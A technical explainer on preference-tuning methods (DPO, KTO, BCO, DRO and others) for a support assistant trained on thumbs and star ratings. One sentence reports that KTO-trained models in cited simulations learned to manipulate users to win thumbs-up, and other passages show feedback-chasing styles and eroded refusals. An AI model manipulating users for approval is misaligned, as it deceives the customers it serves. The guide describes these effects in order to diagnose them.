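**The reference model should be close to the one that wrote the answers.** In the original method, the reference model writes both answers in each pair, but a production log may include answers from several versions of the assistant and from a rival model the team tried. If the current model would hardly ever write the logged answers, training can widen the margin between the two answers in a pair without much effect on what customers read. The guarantee in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) depends on a related condition, that the starting model covers the range of answers well enough. A team can use the model version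 in the rating record to drop the oldest pairs, or at least to test whether they help.

The derivation assumes that the model is flexible enough to express the scores, because it treats each answer's probability as separately adjustable. Real models share weights between answers, so raising one answer's probability can lower another's. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) gives an error bound for DPO that explicitly requires some policy the model can represent to match the true scores. When none does, statisticians call the estimator misspecified. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, showed that DPO can then fail badly even with unlimited, correctly labelled data.

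Their example has three answers with true scores of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable number θ. The answers' probabilities are in the proportion e^θ to e^−θ to 1, so raising the first lowers the second. Each answer starts with a probability of one third. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO correctly learns that users prefer the first to the third, and θ settles near 1 when β = 1. The second answer, which has the highest score but hardly appeared in the data, drops from 33% to 9%, and the average score falls from 2 to 1.85. If most comparisons had been between the first and second answers, θ would have moved the other way and the second answer would have become more likely. Full RLHF with an accurate reward model would not have lowered the average score in either case.

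The toy example overstates the problem because a language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but nobody has measured by how much on production ratings. Gopalan and colleagues tested a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds a correction to each answer's score during training to account for what the model cannot express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons labeled by an AI judge, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. DPO lowered the scores in history and law. The gain from AuxDPO is surprisingly large for training on unrelated preferences, and a team should reproduce it on its own data before relying on it. Checking which comparisons dominate the file takes almost no effort and addresses the same weakness.

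### What IPO, SimPO, ORPO and robust DPO change

In the table, m is the margin, a is an answer's average log-probability per token, and o is the corresponding log-odds, log( eᵃ / (1 − eᵃ) ). The other letters are settings the team chooses.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Needs a reference model? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βm) | Yes |
| IPO | (m − 1/(2β))² | Yes |
| SimPO | −log σ( β(a_w − a_l) − γ ) | No |
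| ORPO | −a_w − λ log σ(o_w − o_l) | No |
| Conservative DPO | −(1 − ε) log σ(βm) − ε log σ(−βm) | Yes |
| Robust DPO | [ −(1 − ε) log σ(βm) + ε log σ(−βm) ] / (1 − 2ε) | Yes |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO (identity preference optimization) to handle pairs where every vote favors the same answer. DPO keeps widening the margin between the two answers, whereas IPO sets a target for it. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so IPO would slightly reduce the worked pair's margin of 6. When one of two equally likely answers always wins, DPO's optimum gives it a probability of 100%. IPO's optimum gives it 62% at β = 1 but still 99% at β = 0.1, so a cautious team needs both IPO and the larger β.

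IPO is a natural fit for an export with one vote per pair, but the evidence for it is thin. Its inventors tested it on toy problems with three or four answers. In Meng and colleagues' comparison on Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, it scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so each probability can still move far from the reference model's.

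SimPO (simple preference optimization) drops the reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token, which are close to what the software uses when it generates text. It also requires the chosen answer to lead by a set amount, γ. If the chosen answer in the worked pair has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 25, their averages after training are −1.90 and −1.96, which are nearly equal. With β = 2 and γ = 1, both within the range that Meng and colleagues recommend, the push factor is 0.71, about twice DPO's 0.35 on the same pair.

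SimPO is attractive when memory is limited or when the logged answers come from so many models that no single reference model resembles them all. However, nothing in its loss holds the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that their models stayed close anyway, and credited a small learning rate, training data from many domains and language models' general resistance to forgetting. A month of questions about returns and deliveries doesn't cover many domains. For an export that narrow, DPO's explicit penalty is safer unless the team mixes in other data.

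ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer with a mild penalty on the rejected one, in a single training run. Hong, Lee and Thorne (*ORPO*, 2024) designed it after they trained a small model on only the chosen answers from Anthropic's dialogue data and found that the rejected answers became more probable too, at a similar pace. Both kinds of answer are conversational replies in much the same style, and the supervised fine-tuning loss has no term that separates them.

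A team that starts from a raw base model can skip a training stage by using ORPO. A company that already has a working assistant has less to gain, and ORPO would train its model to copy the chosen answers even where both options were wrong.

### When the labels are wrong

Conservative and robust DPO both assume that a fraction ε of the labels are backwards. Conservative DPO gives the reversed label a small weight. At ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, it stops increasing the margin at 22, where the model's implied confidence is 90%. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that this loss is biased, meaning that on noisy labels it does not average out to the loss on clean ones. Their robust version removes the bias by subtracting the reversed-label term and rescaling the result. It needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which is 1.6 times as much for 10% wrong labels and 25 times as much for 40%.

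Researchers tested DPO on noisy labels by having GPT-2-large continue film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true score and reversing 40% of the preference labels. Clean data gave an average score of 0.99. With the noise, ordinary DPO reached 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99. Full RLHF fell to 0.78 under the same noise, and applying the same correction to its reward model raised the score to 0.94. Switching to reinforcement learning therefore does not avoid the problem of bad labels, because the errors are in the ratings themselves.

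These tests used old, small models and artificial errors. The robust loss also keeps pushing the margin wider, however large it already is, which matters for sparse logs. At ε = 0.1, it adds a constant 0.125 to the factor that scales DPO's gradient. Over many similar pairs, those with reversed labels offset this push. Nothing offsets it for a pair unlike any other in the file, so that pair's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With few ratings per topic, conservative DPO or early stopping may be wiser than the benchmark suggests.

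Neither method identifies which labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) criticises the use of a single flip rate for this reason and gives each comparison its own reliability weight, which lets the fitted model correct labels that it contradicts. This suits misclicks, but a model fitted mostly to other users also contradicts comparisons from the 40% who like step-by-step instructions, and the method can't distinguish those from mistakes. Before using such weights on production ratings, a team should read some of the pairs with the lowest weights. If those pairs come from a recognisable group of customers, correcting their labels would erase a real preference.

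Choosing among these losses by benchmark score is probably not worth much effort. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned the settings of eight methods with equal care, mainly on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and found that the alternatives performed about as well as DPO or worse. Methods that compare the two answers directly, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, tended to beat those that score each answer separately. The training data was again mostly UltraFeedback, with labels from one AI judge, so the study provides little evidence about misclicks or disagreement among users, where the choice of loss could still matter.

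### Why supervised fine-tuning comes first

OpenAI's guide and Google's *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* both recommend supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers before DPO. According to OpenAI, the model is then already more likely to give the right answers, so DPO needs smaller changes to the weights, which makes training more stable and reduces overfitting.

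DPO and IPO reward movement relative to the reference model, so a model that starts out favoring the rejected answer can still favor it after a successful run. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) derives this for IPO. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 10 higher than the chosen one's. At β = 0.1, IPO's loss reaches zero once training has shifted the difference by 5 toward the chosen answer, which leaves the rejected answer ahead by 5. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer beforehand can close some of the initial gap.

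Fine-tuning on the preferred answers first also helps with old logs. When the model that wrote the answers is no longer available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend training a substitute this way because it brings the reference closer to the text in the pairs. The tuned model becomes the new reference, and its loss on every pair starts again from 0.693. DPO's penalty now applies only to drift from this intermediate model, not to changes made in the first stage, so the team also has to test it against the original.

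The first stage may not need much data. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on different shares of a set of about 208,000 conversations before preference training. With most methods, 5 to 10% of the set was enough to reach at least 95% of the score from the full set. They also found that ORPO, which was designed to make a separate first stage unnecessary, worked better with one. But they started from a base model that had not yet been trained to answer questions. A company that tunes a finished assistant can expect a smaller benefit, and should compare DPO with and without the first stage.

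In the supervised stage, the quality of the answers matters more than the quantity. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment on film reviews that mixed poorer answers into this stage and left the preference pairs untouched. The resulting DPO model scored lower than the version trained without those answers when each was the same distance from its reference model, until both had moved far from their references. Since a preferred answer can still be wrong, the support team should limit the supervised stage to chosen answers that someone has checked against the returns policy.

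## How can a model learn from single thumbs and scores?

The simplest way to train on the support team's thumbs is filtered supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model only on the 400 answers that customers liked. It needs only ordinary SFT, which nearly every fine-tuning service offers.

### What a model learns from liked answers

An answer enters the training file only if the old model wrote it and a customer then rated it and liked it. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards the mix of answers in the file. With enough data and training, it would end at

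π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × P(rated and liked | x, y) / C(x)

where C(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, derived this formula for feedback of any kind. They also showed that full RLHF would aim for the same policy if β were 1 and the reward were the logarithm of the chance of positive feedback. In effect, filtered SFT optimises the rate at which customers press thumbs up.

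Suppose an assistant writes 100,000 answers a month, half in a plain style and half in a chatty one. Customers give a thumbs up to 0.2% of the plain answers and 1% of the chatty ones, so the file of liked answers holds 100 plain answers and 500 chatty ones. A model trained to match that mix writes in the chatty style 83% of the time. If it writes next month's 100,000 answers and the rates stay the same, about 833 chatty answers and 33 plain ones get a thumbs up, and the chatty share of liked answers rises to 96%.

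This calculation doesn't include accuracy. The plain answers might satisfy 80% of customers, with one in 400 of those customers pressing the button. The chatty answers might satisfy only 50%, but one in 50 of those customers would press it because every chatty answer ends with "Did that help?" The worse style would still take over, unless the team could estimate how likely each answer was to get a rating and weight the likes accordingly. A real run with 400 examples and a small learning rate will stop well short of 83%, but it will move in the same direction.

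*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses repeated rounds of this process when users pick one of several outputs, as on the image generator Midjourney. If the team retrains only on the picks, the average reward climbs to the highest level the original model could reach, and every output with a lower reward disappears. When users choose among very many candidates, t rounds are equivalent to full RLHF with β = 1/t, so ten mild rounds move the model as far as one run at β = 0.1.

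Users may also come to like what they see most often. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, added this drift to the theory and found that any output with a large enough initial lead can then take over permanently. Mixing enough fixed data into every round prevents this and leads to the same result from any starting point. In the example above, if half of each training file came from a fixed set with equal numbers of plain and chatty answers, the chatty share would settle at 71%. The support team's fixed set could be answers that someone has checked against the returns policy. Wei and colleagues tested their theory on small image models and GPT-2, with a formula in place of real users, so how fast customers' tastes drift remains unknown.

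*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a more favourable result for a single round. It proves that SFT on only the correct answers raises a lower bound on the model's success rate. The proof replaces the ratio u = π/π_old with 1 + log u, which is never larger. The two are equal at u = 1, but at u = 5 the bound uses only 2.6, so the guarantee weakens as the model moves away from the one that wrote the log. If thumbs are used instead of correctness, the guarantee also covers only the rate of likes.

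### Why a minus sign is not enough

Filtered SFT discards the 1,000 thumbs-down, which are 71% of the team's ratings. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) points out that discarding bad answers hurts most on hard problems, where good answers are rare. Filtered SFT also keeps the model closer to its old behaviour, so the team has to collect new data sooner.

Flipping the sign of the loss trains the model to make disliked answers less probable, but the loss then has no lower limit. Cutting an answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by 4.6, and the next hundredfold cut lowers it by another 4.6. Training therefore keeps reducing the probability of disliked answers, and the ever larger changes to the weights eventually ruin the model's other answers too.

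Le Roux and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the push on each disliked answer by π/π_old, capped at 1. An answer that has become ten times less likely than it was under the old model gets a tenth of the push. Liked answers get the ordinary SFT update. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3 8B reached higher accuracy with this method than with the plain minus sign, PPO or DPO on the same kind of old data. Thumbs, though, are not as reliable as the grades on mathematics answers. The method also needs the probability that the old model gave each logged answer, so the team has to store it or keep the old model to recompute it.

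### KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for single ratings that limits how hard it pushes on both liked and disliked answers. The name refers to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. KTO starts from the same log-ratio as DPO,

h = log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

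and compares it with a reference point z:

loss for a liked answer = λ_D × [ 1 − σ( β(h − z) ) ]

loss for a disliked answer = λ_U × [ 1 − σ( β(z − h) ) ]

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. Suppose both are 1, β is 0.1, the log-ratio is 5 and the reference point is 1. Then σ(0.4) is 0.60, so the loss is 0.40 if the customer liked the answer and 0.60 if she disliked it. Before training, the log-ratio and reference point are both zero, so the loss is 0.5 in either case. The optimiser lowers the loss by making liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable. Neither loss can fall below zero, so a disliked answer can't dominate training forever.

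In theory, z is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of answers the current policy would write. It takes the place of the second answer in DPO. Suppose the model learns to open every reply with "Great question!" and this raises the log-ratio of many liked answers. The average rises too, so h − z barely changes and the loss barely falls. To lower the loss, the model has to learn what sets the liked answers apart.

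Sampling new answers to compute this average would be slow, so KTO estimates it from the batch. With four chats in a batch, the software pairs the first question with the second answer, the second with the third, the third with the fourth, and the fourth with the first. If the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs are 3, −1, 2 and 0, their average is 1, and all four chats use z = 1. If the average is negative, the software sets z to zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues used mismatched pairs because rated answers tend to be unusually good or bad for their own question, which makes their log-ratios extreme. The estimate is biased, but leaving out the reference point lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 53.5% to 49.5%.

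**Misclicks influence KTO less than DPO.** The size of KTO's update for an answer is proportional to σ(u) × (1 − σ(u)), where u = β(h − z). This product peaks at 0.25 when u = 0 and falls below 0.05 once u reaches 3 or −3. If a customer accidentally likes an answer that the rest of the data has made very improbable, her rating has almost no effect in KTO, whereas DPO makes its largest updates on pairs that contradict what the model has learned. However, correct ratings that are hard to learn from, such as a lone complaint about a rare but serious mistake, also have little effect in KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data when the model underfits.

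**The weights correct for unequal numbers of likes and dislikes.** Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio (λ_D × likes) / (λ_U × dislikes) between 1 and 3/2. The support team has 400 likes and 1,000 dislikes, so if it leaves λ_U at 1, λ_D should be between 2.5 and 3.75. With both weights at 1, the default, the dislikes would have 2.5 times the total weight of the likes.

The recommended range comes from experiments on benchmarks, where writing a good answer usually matters more than avoiding a bad one. For toxicity prevention, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight. A shop that must honour its assistant's promises might do the same. A high λ_D also magnifies rating mistakes, since one careless like now counts as much as three dislikes.

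KTO usually needs a learning rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's. With Ethayarajh and colleagues' batch size of 32, one pass through the support team's file takes only 44 training steps, so a run is short enough to repeat with several settings.

### KTO against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on models from 2023 and 2024, using public preference data. For KTO, they split each pair into one liked and one disliked answer. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, as judged by GPT-4. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO was significantly better on Llama models with 7 and 30 billion parameters. The largest gap was on GSM8K, where a Mistral-based model scored 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO.

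They also tested KTO on data that looked more like a log of thumbs. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they could discard 90% of the liked answers, adjust the relative weights of liked and disliked answers, and still do better than DPO on the full set. In another test, with only one answer kept per question, the judge preferred the KTO model's answer to a reference answer 63.1% of the time, against 60.0% for DPO. Both figures have a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so this shows only that KTO can work without pairs.

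Later comparisons are less favourable to KTO. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on Anthropic's dialogue data. This fits Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding that losses comparing two answers directly tend to do better. The choice of learning rate also matters in these comparisons. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes DPO and KTO runs both at 5 × 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the rate Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO.

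A team with real side-by-side votes should therefore start with DPO. A team with only thumbs can't do that, and would learn more from comparing KTO with filtered SFT on its own ratings. KTO makes whatever earns a thumbs-up more likely, and in Williams and colleagues' simulations this came to include manipulating users.

### Training the model as a classifier

Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) treats thumbs as labels in a yes-or-no prediction task, with the language model itself as the classifier. The model's score for an answer is s = βh, and the loss is −log σ(s − δ) if the answer was liked and −log σ(δ − s) if it was disliked. With the numbers from the KTO example (s = 0.5 and δ = 0.1), the loss is 0.51 for a liked answer and 0.91 for a disliked one.

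Jung and colleagues proved that for any liked and disliked answer to the same question, the sum of these losses is greater than the DPO loss on the pair. Reducing the sum therefore also limits the DPO loss, even though the training software never processes the answers as a pair. The gap is smallest when δ lies midway between the two scores, so BCO sets δ halfway between the average scores of liked and disliked answers.

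When one kind of rating is more common, pooling all the ratings pulls the average toward it. Suppose liked answers score 0.5 on average and disliked ones −0.5. The midpoint is 0, but pooling the support team's 1,400 ratings gives an average of −0.21, because most are dislikes. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this drift in BCO when software pools each batch, and corrects it by keeping a separate running average for each kind of rating. KTO's reference point has a related weakness. Its mismatched pairs mostly contain disliked answers, so as training makes disliked answers less probable in general, the estimate can fall to its floor of zero.

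BCO lacks KTO's protection against misclicks, because a label that contradicts the model still changes it strongly. This may matter more than BCO's link to DPO. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave KTO a logarithmic loss of the same shape, the model's GSM8K score fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. But Jung and colleagues found that BCO beat KTO on small models with simulated thumbs, and in two of their tests KTO failed to improve a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Hugging Face's training library includes both methods. According to Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer*, BCO takes the same kind of unpaired data as KTO, so a team can try both on the same file.

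### Star scores

The simplest way to use star ratings is to convert them to thumbs up or down. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest counting scores above a threshold as desirable and those below it as undesirable, and giving extreme scores more weight. If half of all answers get five stars, as with eBay ratings, the threshold should probably be between four and five.

Score-weighted SFT uses the whole rating scale by multiplying each answer's loss by its score. This moves the model towards its old distribution times each answer's average score, just as filtered SFT moves it towards the old distribution times each answer's rate of likes, so the choice of scale matters a great deal. For two equally common answers to the same question, one averaging five stars and the other four, the table shows the better answer's share after training to the optimum.

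| Weight | Ratio | Share of the five-star answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 5 : 4 | 56% |
| Stars minus 3 | 2 : 1 | 67% |
| e to the power of stars | 2.7 : 1 | 73% |

Raw stars make poor weights because even a one-star answer gets a positive weight, so the model learns to copy it. Subtracting 3 makes the weights for one- and two-star answers negative, which brings back the runaway loss. Exponential weights avoid that because they are always positive. The model still copies one-star answers, but each counts only about 1/55 as much as a five-star answer. If the old model is also the reference model, exponential weights lead to the same optimum as full RLHF with the stars as its reward. Dividing the stars by β before taking the exponential controls how far the model moves.

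### Putting the rating or comment in the prompt

A model can also learn from bad answers if they are labelled as bad. In score-conditioned SFT, the team adds "rating: liked" or "rating: disliked" to each prompt and trains on all 1,400 answers. After deployment, the software adds "rating: liked" to every prompt. With unlimited data, the result would match filtered SFT, because the answers labelled "liked" have the same distribution as those in the filtered file. With limited data, the disliked answers might help the model learn what the label means. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests, this method did worse than DPO, although the difference was significant only for models with 13 billion parameters or more.

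Luo and colleagues replaced the label with a written comment. A comment such as "correct, but it took three paragraphs" distinguishes an answer that is too long from one that is wrong, which a thumbs down doesn't. During training, the comment comes before the question, and the model learns to write the answer that received it. When the model is in use, the team supplies the comment it wants, such as "correct, clear and brief". The model can combine what it learned from different comments, so the log doesn't need to contain an answer with all three qualities.

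In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with GPT-5-nano writing the comments. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 27.0% before training, 28.8% after training on a fixed set of comments, and 30.4% after supervised fine-tuning on only the correct answers. Adding rounds of fresh answers and comments raised it to 38.7%, about the same as reinforcement learning with scores. A team with an exported log can use only the fixed-set method, which did worse here than training on only the correct answers. But selecting those answers required an answer key, which a team with thumbs ratings usually lacks.

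The model clearly used the comments. On one test, it scored 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. Comments in the style of ordinary users also worked, although accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with comments in the style of a professional reviewer. In the repeated rounds, praise for brevity made the answers keep getting shorter and training become unstable. Real customers also write comments unrelated to the answer, such as "my parcel still hasn't come", which the team should remove before training.

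### Missing ratings and unpopular topics

| Method | Thumbs down | No rating | Topic with mostly low ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered SFT | Ignores it | Ignores it | Learns little, because few answers qualify |
| Score-weighted SFT | Copies the answer if its weight is positive | Ignores it | Learns little, because weights are small |
| Score-conditioned SFT | Copies the answer under a "disliked" label | Can use an "unrated" label | Sees few examples of "liked" |
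| KTO | Lowers the answer's probability, up to a point | Ignores it | Lowers most of the topic's answers |
| BCO | Lowers the answer's probability | Ignores it | Can give the topic's dislikes less weight |

Most of these methods don't use the support team's 98,600 unrated chats. Most satisfied customers press nothing, so it would be a mistake to count these chats as even mild dislikes. Doing so would also leave 400 likes against 99,600 dislikes, and to balance them, KTO's rule would give each like at least 249 times the weight of a dislike. Counting the unrated chats as likes is less harmful, but mostly teaches the model to keep doing what it already does. Luo and colleagues suggest using an empty comment for missing feedback, but only as an idea for future work.

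Unpopular topics are a bigger problem for methods that use dislikes. Suppose customers like 80% of the rated answers about choosing a coat, but only 10% of those about refunds on sale items, because the shop usually has to refuse. KTO would make most of the refund answers less probable, including the correct refusals. Other answers then become more probable, and some may promise a refund the shop doesn't give.

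To correct this, BCO weights each dislike by the chance that a question of this kind gets a like, divided by the chance that it gets a dislike. A small classifier estimates these chances from the question's text. A dislike then gets a weight of 0.11 for questions about refunds and 4 for questions about coats. This formula assumes equal numbers of likes and dislikes overall. With 400 likes and 1,000 dislikes, all the weights are 2.5 times too small unless the team balances the classifier's data. In Jung and colleagues' test with a 1.6-billion-parameter model, this weighting and the shift by δ together raised the win rate against GPT-3.5 from 12.2% to 16.2%.

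The weighting makes sense if customers dislike refund answers because of the shop's policy. It makes less sense in Jung and colleagues' own example, an assistant that writes well and codes badly. The dislikes of its code are justified, and giving them less weight means the model learns least about coding, the skill it most needs to improve.

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, addressed the same problem with a separate baseline for each question. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), trains a second network to predict a value V(x) for each question and reduces the loss

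½ × ( r − V(x) − τh )²

where r is the rating and τ plays the role of β. Before the policy has moved, V(x) is simply the average rating to expect. If a like counts as 1 and a dislike as 0, a like on a refund answer is 0.9 above expectation and a dislike is only 0.1 below it. For coats, a like is 0.2 above and a dislike 0.8 below. DRO also accepts star scores without a threshold.

This is closer to the theory of RLHF than KTO's shared reference point, because the best policy depends only on how answers to the same question compare. Richemond and colleagues found that DRO clearly beat KTO, but they tested T5 models of at most 3 billion parameters, which were already old in 2024, and used a public dataset instead of customers' thumbs. In a support log with one rating per question, V(x) has to generalise from similar questions, so it will be unreliable for rare ones.

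A team that already uses KTO can get part of the benefit by setting the weights separately for each topic. With 10 likes and 90 dislikes on refunds, the recommended range would give each like 9 to 13.5 times the weight of a dislike. The correct refusals that customers liked would then offset the dislikes that train the model not to refuse. Someone should read all ten likes before training, because each would have so much influence.

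## What is lost by training on a fixed log instead of fresh answers?

The methods described so far all train on answers that already exist. If the support team's tuned model starts to offer free return postage, which the old model never did, the file contains no rating of that offer, though a reward model could at least score it.

That score is only an estimate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model in place of human raters and trained a second on its labels. When they optimised too hard for the second model's score, the first model's score could fall.

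A training method is offline if it uses a fixed log, and online if the model generates new answers during training. These new answers are on-policy, while answers from an older or different model are off-policy.

### Which answers a log covers

Coverage measures how well the logged answers represent what the tuned model might write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, define it through the ratio

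π(y | x) / π_log(y | x)

where π_log is the model that wrote the log. Coverage is good if this ratio stays below a modest limit for every prompt and answer. If the old model offered free postage in one of 1,000 replies to a question and the new one does so in one of 10, the ratio is 100. A mistake in judging that offer now affects 100 times as many customers as it would have before. If the old model never made the offer, the ratio is infinite.

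When the log has poor coverage, several models can reach the same lowest DPO loss, and some of them are terrible. Suppose customers in the returns example compare only the "14 days" and "30 days" answers, and 80% choose "14 days". With β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest when training has raised the odds of "14 days" against "30 days" from 1:2 to 2:1.

| | "14 days" | "30 days" | Everything else | Average DPO loss |
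|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.500 |
| Model B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.500 |

Both tuned models have the lowest possible loss, but model B gives 91% of customers an answer that nobody rated. Full RLHF would distinguish them, because its drift penalty at β = 1 is 0.21 for model A and 1.82 for model B. Model B could score higher overall only if the reward model scored the unrated answers about 1.5 points above "14 days".

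Song and colleagues proved that DPO is guaranteed a good result only if the log covers every policy that training might produce. If reward scores are bounded, full RLHF needs coverage only for policies near the reference model, because it measures drift from that model on answers written during training.

The solution DPO reaches depends largely on how the model's shared weights connect one answer to another. Song and colleagues simulated 100 possible answers described by 16 features, with ratings for only 50 of them. DPO made the best answer more likely even though nobody had rated it. When they simulated 500 answers with no features in common and ratings for half, DPO raised the average probability of the unrated answers, although the ratings gave no information about which of those were good. Language models generalise between similar answers, so missing coverage is often harmless in practice,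 but you can't tell from the DPO loss when it is harmful.

A team can recover part of the protection without a reward model. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, trains the model on logged pairs with DPO and also has it write fresh answers. Nobody has to rate these answers, because they serve only to measure and limit the model's drift. On a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, adding the fresh answers raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49. The support team could generate such answers using the prompts from its 98,600 unrated chats. HyPO still did worse than PPO, so limiting drift doesn't replace everything a reward model provides.

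### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO can also go wrong on the answers in the log. The table reuses the worked pair from the DPO section and adds a second possible training result, again with β = 0.1.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −45 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen answer rises | −38 | −49 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Both answers fall | −42 | −60 | 13 | 0.24 |

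In the last row, the chosen answer is about seven times less likely than before training, yet the loss is the lowest of the three because the rejected answer's probability fell much further. The lost probability from both answers has moved to other answers.

Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Using a single prompt with one-word answers, they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

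The model represents the answers "No" and "Never" with similar vectors, and DPO pushes the model along the difference between them. Most of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, cancels out of that difference, so the push can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

Longer answers have the same problem. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They could predict which pairs did the most damage with a similarity score,

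CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. The angle brackets denote the inner product. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented the loss of refusals, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

Production logs are likely to contain many such pairs, because regenerating an answer often changes only its wording. A customer might prefer "No, sale items are final" to "No, we can't take those back". Training on that pair could make "Yes" more likely, even though the shop doesn't take back sale items. Razin and colleagues found that similarity measures based on the words themselves did not identify the harmful examples, so text overlap isn't a reliable way to find these pairs. The team can instead compute CHES with the model it is about to train.

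A fall in the probability of the chosen answers is a reason to check the model's fresh answers, but it doesn't prove that the run has failed. In the next experiments, some fall accompanied improvement, up to a point.

### Training too far, and answers that grow too long

Direct methods can over-optimise even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They tried DPO, IPO and a related loss called SLiC at seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

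Win rates first rose as the models moved away from the reference, then fell. When β allowed a lot of drift, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while IPO kept drift under better control than the other two losses. The win rates roughly followed the curve

d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are fitted constants. Researchers had earlier used the same curve for full RLHF.

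Neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer predicted the quality of what it wrote, so a team can't use these measures to decide when to stop training. The one-quarter mark probably doesn't apply to the support team's file because the file is so small, but the team can save several checkpoints during a run and have people compare fresh answers from each.

Length is the easiest symptom to spot. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

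The fixed log helps explain the jump in length. DPO's implied score, which is based on the log-ratio to the reference model, hardly depended on length for the logged answers, but length explained 30 to 46% of the score's variation for the tuned model's own answers. The logged comparisons are between answers of about 80 tokens, so they contain little evidence that 160 tokens is too many.

Park and colleagues added a length term to the loss:

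loss = −log σ( β × margin + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

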